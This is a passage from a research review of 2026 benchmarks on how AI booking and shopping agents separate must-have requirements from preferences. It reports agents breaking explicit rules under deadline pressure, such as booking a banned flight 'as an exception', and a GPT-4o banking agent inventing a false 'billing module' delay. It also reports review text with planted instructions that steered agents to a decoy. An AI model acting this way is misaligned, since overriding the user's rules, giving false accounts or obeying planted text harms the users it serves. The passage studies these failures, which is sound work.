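| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.57% | 69.43% | 2.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.05% | 39.78% | 18.7 points |

The test set looks slightly easier than average for the first three models, but this can't explain the 7B model's result. Chance would typically move its score by about 2 points in a random sample of 362 tasks, so a difference of nearly 19 points is far too large to be luck.

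Something else about the test probably changed. Two LLaVA models show a similar jump between the main results and the training experiment, from 19.73% to 39.86% and from 25.28% to 42.93%. The training experiment may have used a different prompt, such as one asking the model to list the requirements before answering, which helped weaker models even before training. If so, changing the instructions alone would have improved results more than the training did, but the published results don't establish this.

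The discrepancy affects two conclusions. The gain from FTF-RL is 16 points, but comparing 55.80% with the 21.05% in the main results would make it look more than twice as large. Labels also helped the 7B model less, raising its score on the test set from 39.78% to 62.81%, a gain of 23 points instead of nearly 37. Training therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from labels, without the model needing them.

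### Misreadings by newer agents

FTF-Bench tested models from 2025 and earlier. They chose from a single screenshot and could not search, ask the user a question or place an order. Later studies test newer models and agents with tools. None repeats the comparison between labelled and unlabelled requests, but some count misreadings more directly.

In *ASTOR*, Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) had a language model translate each request into a formal optimisation problem, marking every condition as hard or soft. A conventional solver then found the best option. Because the model writes down its interpretation, a reader can see each misreading without inferring it from the final choice.

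In 180 trip-planning problems adapted from TravelPlanner, Gemini 3.7 Flash marked 17 of 124 preferences as mandatory (14%) and 5 of 116 mandatory requirements as preferences (4%). Eleven of the 17 preferences marked as mandatory did no harm. Marking a mandatory requirement as a preference can lead to a violation, but none of the five cases caused a failure, probably because the solver still tries to satisfy a requirement marked as a preference and drops it only when it conflicts with something more important.

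Goel and colleagues also tested requests adapted from COMPASS, in which fixed phrases mark each condition as "required" or "preferred". The model met only 57.6% of the hard constraints on average when it answered directly, but all of them when it wrote a program and let a solver choose. The labels were equally clear both times, so the difference must come from a step after reading them. This gap may be unusually large, because some of the direct answers may have been unusable rather than wrong, and the same model met 99% of the hard constraints when it answered the TravelPlanner problems directly.

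Clear wording was not enough for older models either. In some Flex-TravelPlanner scenarios, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 went over budget to grant a wish, even though the wish began with "I prefer" and ended with "if possible".

*WorldTravel* tested GPT-5.2 with instructions to ignore all soft constraints, which are the user's wishes. The share of feasible itineraries rose from 32.67% to 33.33% with text (one more itinerary out of 150) and from 19.33% to 21.33% with images (three more). If the model had often sacrificed a must-have for a wish, removing the wishes should have helped much more. However, the hard constraints in that test cover only timing, so they compete less directly with the wishes than a price limit does with a free breakfast.

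Evidence from ATLAS-Bench fits the misreading explanation better. Zhang and colleagues attributed 33.7% of 1,826 agent failures to a poor understanding of what the user wanted, the largest category, and 26.2% to tool use, the second largest. Among the weaker models, tool-use errors were the most common, at 35.3%. But understanding what the user wanted covers much more than knowing which requirements are mandatory, including what kind of place the user is looking for and where.

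Agents can also misread priorities when they are given a user profile. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated Chinese online store and gave some of them a description of the customer's habits and tastes. Of the errors Claude Sonnet 4 made in using these profiles, 35.71% involved turning limited information into overly strict conditions, and 55.82% involved leaving out known preferences. GPT-5 classified the errors, so these proportions depend on its judgement.

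Newer agents can also meet every must-have requirement but misapply the buyer's preferences. In a case from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a simulated marketplace, a buyer wanted a product for at most $140 with at least 12 months of warranty, and asked the agent to put quality first among the products that qualified. Of the two that did, one cost $91 and had a quality score of 82, and the other cost $108 and scored 96. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the cheaper one, which violated no requirement but ignored the buyer's request to put quality first.

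*CAVEAT* (2026), which tests shopping agents on sites designed to steer their choices, similarly found that failed attempts often ended with a product that met the hard requirements but was not the best available. On its hardest tasks, all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures ended this way, and each time the agent stopped at the first of 88 pages of results. An agent that misread the must-haves would be unlikely to meet them so consistently.

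### When the correct label is unclear

All these comparisons treat one set of labels as correct, but people don't always agree on what is mandatory. Reviewers checked 133 requirements from ATLAS-Bench and agreed with 97.74% of the labels for whether a requirement was factual or a matter of judgement, but with only 89.47% of the labels for whether it was hard or soft. A model's answer may therefore differ from the official label without being a misreading of the user's request.

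One mistake that Goel and colleagues describe involves a request about a makerspace (a shared workshop). The request describes its most important wish as "the one thing we will not trade". The model marked that wish as a hard constraint, as many readers would, but the answer key counts it as a preference.

Users also change their minds about priorities. Lee and colleagues studied U-Define, the planning tool that asks users to mark each requirement as hard or soft, and found that five participants relabeled soft preferences as hard after seeing a plan that did not satisfy those preferences well enough. An agent that correctly followed the original labels would still have produced a plan that the user rejected.

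## Requirements left unchecked, forgotten or outweighed

An agent can know which requirements are mandatory and still book the wrong room. In the Lyon example, it might list "non-smoking" as a must-have but never open the page that gives the smoking rule. It might read the €140 limit at the start but no longer take it into account when it fills in the form. Or it might consider the limit and book the €165 room anyway because the reviews are so good. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need experiments that change one thing at a time.

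### A booking test with one change at a time

In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) ran such an experiment on 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The test has 192 situations in 16 domains, including flights, hotel rooms, laptops, phone plans and plumbers. In each situation, the agent receives a request, a page with six options, the user's personal details, a dated log of the user's preferences and some standing instructions. The instructions include taking the cheapest option that meets the user's requirements and staying within a fixed budget. The log contains the requirement, for example that the user needs a nonstop flight.

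The six options have fixed roles:

| Option | Meets the requirement | Other features | Result of booking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | No | Lowest price of all | Breaks a must-have |
| Correct choice | Yes | Lowest price among those that qualify | Correct |
| Decoy | Yes | Costs 10–25% more, highest rating | Pays too much |
| Upgrade | Yes | Has a feature the user never requested | Pays too much |
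| Two fillers | No | None of note | Breaks a must-have |

In 12% of the test situations, no qualifying option fits the budget, so the agent should book nothing. In these cases, the decoy would exceed the budget too.

Each situation runs once as a control and nine more times with a single change:

- An older log entry contradicts the current requirement.
- The log says the user is undecided and wants the agent to ask.
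- The decoy moves to the top with a sponsored label.
- The decoy gets a scarcity banner and a countdown.
- The checkout page has an optional extra already selected.
- The form requests personal details that the service does not need.
- A review of the decoy contains instructions addressed to AI assistants.
- The user adds a requirement after the agent's first action.
- The user repeats the existing requirement after the agent's first action.

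The published results cover 151 of the situations, with 2,567 control runs across the 17 models. To succeed, an agent has to place the right order, protect the user's data, ask for permission where the instructions require it and report truthfully. Success rates across all variants ranged from 2% for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 82% for Gemma-4-31B. A simple rule-based program succeeded every time with the same information, so the tasks are solvable. The models ran with reasoning off or set to low, and the tests included none of the leading commercial models, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 perform.

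### Breaking the requirement or paying too much

In the control runs, the agents booked the cheapest option 14% of the time, even though information in the log ruled it out. They booked the more expensive decoy in another 11% of runs and the upgrade in 9%. Liu reports that 19% of control runs violated the requirement, which presumably includes bookings of the fillers. The agents therefore overpaid about as often as they broke the requirement. A traveller who needs a nonstop flight could still use the decoy, but not the cheapest flight.

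The score for correct choices accounts for both errors. The table below gives this score for five of the models. The second column covers all the variants, the third only runs with an outdated log entry, and the fourth only runs with an urgency banner.

| Model | Correct choice | Requirement broken | Decoy booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 90% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71% | 1% | 12% |
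| Granite-4.2-30B | 67% | 5% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 65% | 17% | 9% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 37% | 54% | 21% |

Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120B differ by only six points in correct choices, but gpt-oss-120B broke the requirement far more often. A user with a firm condition should strongly prefer the Qwen model, although it would sometimes cost them more than necessary.

### Attributes the agent never looked up

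In 46% of Liu's test situations, the results page does not show whether an option meets the requirement, so the agent has to open the details pages or guess. Liu does not report separate violation rates for situations with hidden and visible attributes, so it is unclear how much of the 19% violation rate came from skipping this check.

Another experiment recorded what the agents looked up. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, in which a model has to request each piece of information separately. Eight models chose between coffee products. Wadi and Ma varied whether each request carried a simulated $10 cost and whether the instructions clearly asked for the lowest price per weight or used vaguer wording. These are the shares of sessions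 in which the models chose the product with the lowest unit price:

| Instructions | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, the models often did not check the package weight, which is needed to calculate a unit price. They also tended to skip the cents, which the shop stored separately from the dollars. Because that split is artificial, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field, but models could still skip the weight.

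The cost lowered the rate by 60 points when the goal was vague and by only 11 when it was specific. A clear instruction seems to make a model look up the attribute it needs, even when the lookup costs money. This is encouraging for must-haves, because "non-smoking" names the attribute to check. But Tool-Lab measures whether an agent finds the best value, and every coffee on offer might have been acceptable. Skipping a request may also have been sensible if the models treated the $10 as the user's money, because checking the weight of a bag of coffee could cost more than it saved.

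Real services make some facts slower to reach, though they rarely charge for opening a page. In *CAVEAT*'s simulated marketplaces, drip pricing means that the search results show the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the user needs appears only on the product page. In 35 of 60 attempts with drip pricing on, GPT-5.6 Terra, set to low reasoning effort, bought something other than the best product, and each time it bought the drip-priced one.

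Whether such a mistake breaks a must-have depends on the user's price limit. Suppose a user needs a laptop with 16 GB of memory. One model is listed at $900 with 8 GB but costs $1,050 with 16 GB, and a rival with 16 GB costs $980. An agent that compares $900 with $980 picks the first model and overpays by $70. If the user also set a limit of $1,000, the purchase breaks that requirement.

Agents can also reject a good product over a fact they got wrong. *CAVEAT* reports 23 attempts in which the agent found the best product but ruled it out because it misread, forgot or misjudged something, most often by confusing the list price with the price the user would pay. The 23 attempts came from 19 combinations of model, task and condition. In 13 of those combinations, the agent got the fact right on another try and succeeded, so the models were capable of the comparison.

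### What a reminder shows about forgetting

If a requirement has lost its influence by the time the agent books, repeating it should help. In Liu's reminder variant, the user restates the requirement after the agent's first action, without adding information. Bookings of the cheapest, unsuitable option fell from 14.4% to 4.2%. Most of these violations were therefore avoidable, since the agents could find a suitable option and already had the information they needed to know that the requirement applied.

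It is less clear that the agents had forgotten the requirement. The reminder comes after one action in a task that allows up to 14, so they had little time to forget. The requirement is also presented differently, as one entry in a log of past preferences in the control and as a direct message from the user in the reminder. Agents may have given the log entry little weight from the start, or read it as a habit and the message as an order. The reminder could also have prompted some agents to open a details page they would otherwise have skipped, which would mean they originally failed because they hadn't checked. Sending the reminder at different points, and counting the pages that agents open before and after it, would help separate these explanations.

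Adding an outdated entry that contradicted the requirement raised violations only from 19% to 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confusion between old and new entries was therefore probably not the problem.

The reminder did not reduce overpaying: agents booked the decoy in 13.3% of runs, compared with about 11% in the control. This makes sense because the user repeated only the requirement, which the decoy meets, and not the instruction to take the cheapest suitable option. Overall success rose by about 2 points, which could also be due to chance. An agent that avoids the unsuitable flight may still fail by picking the decoy, or by choosing correctly and then breaking one of the rules on personal data.

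Success rose by 10 points when the user's message added a second requirement. Liu attributes the rise to the options available rather than to skill at handling updates. The new requirement ruled out both the decoy and the previously correct choice, leaving the upgrade as the only option that met both requirements. Decoy bookings fell to 1.6%, but the agents booked the upgrade in only 53.8% of runs.

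Agents also ignored recorded instructions when no option with a low price or high rating conflicted with them. The user names two personal details that the agent may share only after asking, and in 22% of control runs the agent sent one without asking. When the log recorded that the user was undecided and wanted to be consulted, agents asked in only 46% of runs. Agents are also told in their prompt that the user is busy and that each question interrupts them, which might explain these failures. But the models that asked more unnecessary questions generally succeeded less often, partly because the smallest models kept repeating the same question.

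### When distance outweighs the goal

An agent can also break a requirement that is still in its context because a salient feature, such as a short distance or a low price, outweighs it. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four chatbots in the original post all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

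Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how distance and the goal combine. They gave seven open-weight models the car-wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked the same about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. For each distance d, they calculated a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers:

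s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. If the model treated the car's presence as a must-have, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, the researchers found roughly this relationship:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here δ is a negative number that stays about the same at all distances. The need for the car lowers the score, but distance continues to matter as much as it does for coffee. Four of the models show the pattern:

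| Model | Coffee at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift (δ) | Car-wash answer first becomes "drive" at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

A score of +4.9 means that Qwen3-32B assigns "walk" more than 100 times the probability of "drive". GPT-OSS-120B answers the car wash question correctly at every distance, but only because it starts with little preference for walking. Its shift is no larger than that of models that answer incorrectly.

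As with the weighted scores in the ride example, a large enough advantage in other respects can outweigh the requirement. This result covers only the models' answers, not how they compute them.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they put a wider set of everyday questions to 14 models. For 19 scenarios, they wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading cue. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, includes similar questions about unstated physical constraints, and models answered 40% of them correctly on average. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to models not applying what they know, since they can explain that a car wash needs a car.

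A low price influenced the models less than distance did. In another part of the experiment, Li and colleagues offered a cheaper venue that could not provide the service and varied its price from $0 to $500. Price affected the scores of all six models, but at every price five of them still chose the venue that could provide the service. The sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, did so at 46% of the prices.

Unlike a booking agent, which is told its must-haves, these models are not told that the car has to be there. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the missing fact, such as that a couch is far too heavy to carry, it mainly helped the models that had been overlooking such facts. With the clause, Llama 4 Scout chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than with an irrelevant clause of the same length. An agent should therefore be less likely to override a written limit of €140 than an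 unstated need for a car.

Stronger models also made the opposite mistake more often. On 100 human-checked scenarios, the five best models missed an applicable constraint in at most 4% of trials, but still followed it in 12–19% of trials after a small edit had removed it. This second mistake resembles over-constraining. The ten models tested did worst on constraints that require an object to be at the destination, as in the car wash example. They chose correctly in 73% of those trials, compared with 92–100% for the other types.

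### Sponsored labels, banners and search rankings

Shops and booking sites decide which features an agent notices first, and they often earn more from some products than others. *CAVEAT* measures what happens when they use that power. Its 52 standard tasks cover nine simulated marketplaces, with about 70 products per task. Exactly one product meets every hard requirement and is best on every preference. Each task runs with and without eight common sales techniques, which change only how the products, prices and facts are presented.

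Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts without the techniques and 17.3% with them. Every family did worse. To see which techniques mattered, the researchers switched them on one at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort on 20 general shopping tasks:

| Techniques switched on | Best product bought |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
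| Ranking that favours the platform's products | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | 83.3% |
| Any one of the other five | 90.0–98.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

In a separate test, one inferior product was moved into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agents opened its page in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Opening the page in 15 more attempts can't account for 48 more purchases, so the position must also have changed how the agents judged the product.

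None of these figures is a violation rate, since many of the failed purchases still met every hard requirement.

The effects in Liu's test were much smaller. A sponsored label combined with the top position in the list raised decoy bookings from 11% to 12%, and a scarcity banner with a countdown raised them to 14%. Neither had a clear effect on overall success. When an extra was preselected, agents bought it in 11.3% of the bookings where the user didn't want it, compared with none in the control. These purchases broke an instruction, since the user had forbidden unrequested extras. But preselection also helped users who did want the extra, reducing the share of bookings that left it out from 40% to 22%.

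Hidden instructions influenced AI assistants more than advertising did. When a review contained an instruction to book the decoy, the assistants booked it in 33% of runs, up from 12%. The form with unnecessary fields lowered success the most, by 14 points, but it affected users' privacy rather than the choice of option.

### Why the steering effects differ

The two tests differ mainly on sponsored placement, and less on urgency than the headline figures suggest. In *CAVEAT*, scarcity and popularity cues were among the five techniques that each lowered the rate of best purchases by at most 10 points. In Liu's test, the banner raised decoy bookings by about 3 points.

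The number of options probably explains much of it. Liu's agents see all six options and their prices on one page, so moving the decoy to the top doesn't hide the others. With dozens of products, a prominent one can lead an agent to stop looking before it reaches the best. *CAVEAT* provides good evidence for this. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all eight techniques in 90.0% of attempts when there were about 70 products. With 2,112 products, it never bought the best one when the techniques were on, but did in 90.0% of attempts when they were off.

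Liu suggests that the instructions also matter, because the user states a simple rule to take the cheapest option that qualifies. *CAVEAT* tasks can name several preferences without ranking them, and agents then decided for themselves which took priority. When a request for a laptop mentioned two preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the laptop that best met the first preference, among those it had inspected, in 45 of 50 attempts. When the researchers swapped the order, it followed the new first preference in 41 of 50.

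Liu did not vary the rule, so its role is unproven, but a separate set of tasks about cancelling subscriptions suggests that stating a rule helps agents resist pressure. In these tasks, a simulated company tried to keep the customer with a discount or a pause. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, agents accepted none in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, they accepted an offer or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three models accounted for almost all of these.

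Differences between the models are a less convincing explanation. In *CAVEAT*, more reasoning made agents harder to steer, so Liu's models, which reasoned little or not at all, should have been easier to influence. However, many of them already chose badly in the control, which left less room for advertising to worsen their choices.

The wording of the label could matter too. Liu's decoy carried the words "Sponsored" and "Best match for you" together. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes earlier research showing that shopping agents respond differently to sponsored labels and platform endorsements. If one deters agents and the other attracts them, the combined label would seem to have little effect even though each part had one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures marketing cues by the extra price they can offset, also found that agents respond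 to some cues and not others, and that they strongly favour options shown early. A test that moves a product and labels it at the same time can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the label.

Neither test adequately measures whether advertising leads agents to break must-haves. Liu's labels and banners promote an option that meets the requirement, so an agent that follows them wastes money but still meets the requirement. *CAVEAT* picks the promoted products at random from everything except the best one, but its main score does not separate unsuitable purchases from acceptable ones. Measuring this effect would require promoting a product that fails a must-have and counting how often agents buy it.

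### Checklists, filters and a tool for verifying the choice

Listing the rules again in the prompt should help if agents overlook them. Liu gave two models a checklist of the six things the test would score. Overall success rose from 40% to 49% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B and by 5 points for Qwen3.5-9B. A filter that removed promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields from the agent's view added 5 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. With the filter, Gemma almost stopped sharing personal details unnecessarily, which probably accounts for most of the filter's benefit. Neither result shows how many fewer must-have requirements the agents broke.

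General advice to think about requirements helped even less on the everyday questions from Li and colleagues. When told to list the necessary conditions first, none of four models became significantly better at applying a constraint only when it held. GPT-5.4 became slightly worse because it applied absent constraints more often.

The largest gains came from changing how an agent searches. *CAVEAT* tested two aids for GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks with 2,112 products. One was a written record of the user's requirements and preferences, made before browsing and kept fixed. The other was a tool the agent could call before buying to justify that it had searched enough and to look for missing or conflicting facts. The agent bought the best product in 0% of attempts without the aids, 6.7% with the record alone, 66.7% with the tool alone and 80.0% with both. Putting the same advice in the prompt raised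 the rate to only 13.3%.

If forgetting the request had been the main problem, the fixed record should have helped much more. The agent apparently remembered the request well enough but stopped searching too soon. Each percentage probably comes from only 15 attempts. The agent already met the hard requirements without either aid, so the gain was in finding a better product.

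## When no option meets every must-have

An agent can read a request correctly, search thoroughly and still find no option that meets every must-have. Suppose the passengers in the ride example open the app after rides B and E have gone. They still need four passenger seats, arrival by 14:00 and a price of at most $40.

| Ride | Must-have broken | Result of ordering it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Seats | One passenger stays behind |
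| C | Price | The group pays $6 over its limit |
| D | Arrival | The group arrives 20 minutes late |

No ride now meets all three must-haves. If the passengers gave up any one of them, exactly one ride would qualify. The agent therefore needs to know which one they would give up, and it can't learn that from the list of rides.

### Four possible responses

The agent can respond in one of four ways:

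- It can abstain, which means ordering nothing and telling the passengers that no ride meets all three requirements.
- It can ask which requirement may give way, for example whether they could pay $46 or arrive at 14:20.
- It can propose a near miss and label it as one, by offering ride C, pointing out that it costs $6 too much and waiting for approval.
- It can order ride C and say nothing about the price.

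Abstaining is right when the agent cannot reach the user or the user has ruled out any compromise. Asking is better when the user is available and could relax any of several requirements, because the agent doesn't know whether the passengers have a train to catch at 14:10 or only $40 between them. Offering a labelled near miss saves a message when one option is clearly the closest, as when DiDi's assistant offered a ride above the user's $40 limit and asked for confirmation. But it also steers the user. Passengers who see only ride C may never learn that ride D costs $22, so the agent should mention both in this case.

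It would be wrong for the agent to order ride C without asking, unless the passengers had said earlier that they would pay up to $50 when nothing cheaper was available. In that case, the order would break no requirement.

The agent also has to stop before it changes anything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem, which left the traveller with no flight. In this test, an agent counts as abstaining if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification, but not if it stops without an explanation or carries out the action with a warning.

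*AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one and abstain in the other. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. One that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can expect at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining, so better booking agents will not necessarily be better at declining to book. Conflicting requirements are only one of the test's eight reasons to abstain. Others include missing details and failing tools.

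When an agent chooses an option in one of the unanswerable tasks from Ju and colleagues, or in a SovereignPA-Bench situation with no affordable option, it may not have noticed that no option qualified.

### The agentic pressure explanation

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that some agents knowingly break the rule to finish the task. They call the cause agentic pressure, a situation in which acceptable options run out while the consequences of failure get worse. The term describes the agent's circumstances and does not imply that the model feels anything. Pressure can come from a shortage of time or money, tools that keep failing, or a user who stresses the task's urgency.

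For the explanation to hold, three things must be true when the agent breaks the rule:

1. The agent has recognised that no permitted action will complete the task.
2. It still has the rule in view and understands that it applies.
3. It favours completing the task over keeping the rule.

In one example, a traveller must reach Tokyo by 09:00 and the agent may not book air travel. The agent searches the trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, and confirms after several retries that nothing else meets the deadline. It writes that it has exhausted the train options and must put the traveller's arrival first. It then books a flight "as an exception". In a matching example without the urgency, the agent finds the same conflict and refuses.

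The Tokyo example fits all three conditions, but it is one case. Jiang and Tang also ran two sets of experiments to test whether the pattern is general.

### Longer tasks and unreliable tools

The first experiments used TravelPlanner with extra rules, such as a minimum hotel rating and a ban on unauthorised vendors. In one version, the task ran to more than 50 steps instead of the usual 10 to 20, and the agent received no corrections along the way. In another, the tools sometimes returned temporary errors, incomplete results or badly formatted text.

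Both changes lowered the share of constraints that the plans met. The share fell more for the user's hard constraints than for common-sense ones, so a plan could look workable and still exceed the budget. Jiang and Tang plot these results without stating the rates in the text.

Agents became less reliable in the experiments when tasks were longer or tools were faulty, but this is weak evidence for agentic pressure because neither condition made the user's requirements impossible to meet. An agent that exceeded the budget after 50 steps may have lost track of it among dozens of search results, or been so occupied with retries that it planned badly. Either would produce the same drop in scores without the agent deciding to break a rule.

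### Tasks that set the goal against a rule

In the second experiments, Jiang and Tang adapted 1,000 tasks from TravelPlanner, two general tests of web browsing and tool use, and a set of medical scenarios they wrote themselves. They added strict rules so that breaking one was the easiest way to succeed, and sometimes the only way. Each task had a low-pressure and a high-pressure version.

| Model | Compliance, low pressure | Compliance, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
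|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Compliance is the share of applicable constraints that the agent meets at each step, averaged over the steps of a task. So an agent that obeys one rule for nine steps and breaks it on the tenth, when it books the flight, still scores 90%.

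All five models complied less under high pressure than under low pressure. GPT-4o failed 28.9% of the checks under low pressure and 45.5% under high pressure, so the added pressure accounts for only about a third of its high-pressure failure rate.

Jiang and Tang also argue that breaking rules helped agents reach their goals, which would suggest that the agents deliberately gave up compliance for success. GPT-4o's results fit this well, since its goal success rose by 8 points as its compliance fell, but Llama-3-70B gained only 2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most compliance and also reached fewer goals, which looks more like a general decline in performance. Goal success is also hard to interpret, because on an impossible task it counts both a justified refusal and finishing the task by breaking a rule as success.

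### Rival explanations

Only some of the 1,000 tasks were impossible to complete without breaking a rule. In the others, an agent may have broken a rule because it overlooked a permitted option. Jiang and Tang do not report the two groups separately, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from weak planning.

Forgetting the rule is a good explanation for some models' failures but not for others'. Jiang and Tang attribute Qwen3-8B's failures mainly to forgotten constraints. When they repeated the rules prominently in the instructions, Qwen3-32B's compliance under high pressure rose from 32.8% to 40.9%, which fits forgetting as a cause. GPT-4o's compliance fell slightly, from 54.5% to 51.1%, so forgetting was probably not its main problem.

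The agent may also have believed that the user wanted an exception. A traveller who stresses that arriving by 09:00 is vital might mean that the deadline now matters more than the ban on flying. Booking the flight without asking would still be wrong, but the cause would be a misreading of the user's priorities rather than a preference for finishing tasks. This possibility matters because Jiang and Tang distinguish agentic pressure from urgent wording in a prompt, but acknowledge that their experiments create pressure through text such as urgency cues.

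Jiang and Tang tested their explanation with a method called pressure isolation. One model call turns the user's messages and the tools' error logs into a neutral summary, and a second call plans from the summary alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop in compliance between low and high pressure shrank from 22.4 points to 12.5, but for GPT-4o it shrank only from 16.6 to 14.6. They conclude that the agents were responding to pressure. But a summary also gives the planner less text to read and removes confusing error messages, so it should also help an agent that was forgetting rules or planning badly.

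### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

The reasoning agents write before acting is the most direct evidence that they knowingly override rules. Jiang and Tang used GPT-4o to rate this reasoning from 0 to 5, where 0 is a firm refusal, 2 is a violation through confusion or forgetting, and 5 is an explicit argument that the goal justifies breaking the rule. GPT-4o's own reasoning averaged 4.6, Gemini's 4.4 and Qwen3-8B's 1.6.

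An average rating near 2 could come from many confused violations or from a mixture of refusals and deliberate violations. GPT-4o's average of 4.6 is much clearer, because at most about 13% of its ratings can have been 2 or lower. The rest of its rated reasoning at least considered an exception. Three human annotators rated 300 examples, and their majority verdict matched the judge's 92.3% of the time.

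Although that agreement shows that people and the judge read the text the same way, the text may still not give the real cause of the choice. A model may choose the flight for another reason, such as its prominence in the search results, and then write a justification that fits.

In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) report that an AI agent sometimes invented obstacles when its rules prevented it from giving customers what they asked for. The agent was a GPT-4o banking assistant, tested at J.P. Morgan. The researchers gave it increasingly strict rules that ruled out honest answers one by one, for example by forbidding it to drop its role as a bank employee. It never invented an obstacle in 360 turns of conversation under the milder rules, but did so in six of eight 60-turn conversations under stricter ones. It told one customer about a delayed hand-off to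 a "billing module", although its instructions mentioned no such module.

These rates don't carry over to booking agents, because the setup deliberately blocked honest answers and earlier additions to the prompt had hinted at evasive strategies. The invented obstacles also appeared in messages to a customer, while Jiang and Tang studied reasoning written before an action. Still, the study shows that the same model can give a plausible, specific and false reason for what it is doing. In a booking service, this would be a fifth response when no option meets every must-have, in which the agent orders nothing but blames an outage. The user might then try again an hour later, even though raising the price limit would have solved the problem.

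A better way to test an agent's stated reason is to change the circumstance it cites and see whether its choice changes. The two Tokyo examples do this for urgency. Repeating such pairs many times, on tasks where no option meets every must-have, would give much stronger evidence than rating the agent's reasoning.

### The follow-up from September 2026

*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) presented a new version of the argument six months later. Its results table for the deliberate conflicts is identical to the one in the March paper, so it does not revise the figures or independently replicate them. It leaves out the experiments with longer tasks and unreliable tools and adds a mathematical model.

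In the model, the agent picks the action a with the lowest loss:

L(a) = P × p(a) + λ × v(a)

Here P is the pressure, p(a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that action a fails to reach the goal, v(a) is 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for breaking a rule. Pressure rises as the remaining work grows relative to the remaining time or money, and urgent messages multiply it.

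If no permitted action can reach the goal, refusing is certain to miss it and has a loss of P. Breaking the rule has a loss of P × q + λ, where q is the chance that the violation fails too. The agent therefore breaks the rule when

P × (1 − q) > λ

Jiang and colleagues give the threshold for a violation as P > λ, meaning that the pressure exceeds the penalty. This is correct only if the violation is certain to work. If it has an even chance of working, the pressure has to exceed twice the penalty.

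In this model, a rule is a fixed penalty that enough pressure can outweigh, just as two satisfied wishes could outweigh a must-have in the weighted scores for the ride example. A true must-have would need an infinite penalty. But Jiang and colleagues describe the equations as conceptual and do not fit them to data. Their conclusion that violations become mathematically optimal follows from the loss they assumed, and the experiments do not show that language models minimise a similar loss.

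### Working out which requirement matters least

To offer a compromise, an agent needs to know which one to offer. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested whether an agent can infer this from the conversation. The test has 122 requests to a car database, and in each one, no car meets all of the user's requirements. The user will not compromise on the make, body style, transmission or driven wheels, but has two or four further requirements, such as a maximum price or a minimum year.

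Each of these further requirements has a hidden weight. GPT-5 wrote a short description of the user that conveys the weights indirectly, and another model plays that user and answers the agent's questions. The correct response is to drop the requirement with the lowest weight and recommend the car that best fits the rest.

Kurmaz compared three ways of estimating importance:

- With local weighting, the agent asks about one requirement at a time and gives it an importance between 0 and 1, based on how the user words that answer.
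- With global weighting, the agent reads the whole conversation at the end and assigns all the weights together, so that they add up to 1.
- With pairwise ranking, the agent decides which of two requirements matters more, for every pair and in both orders, and ranks the requirements by their number of wins.

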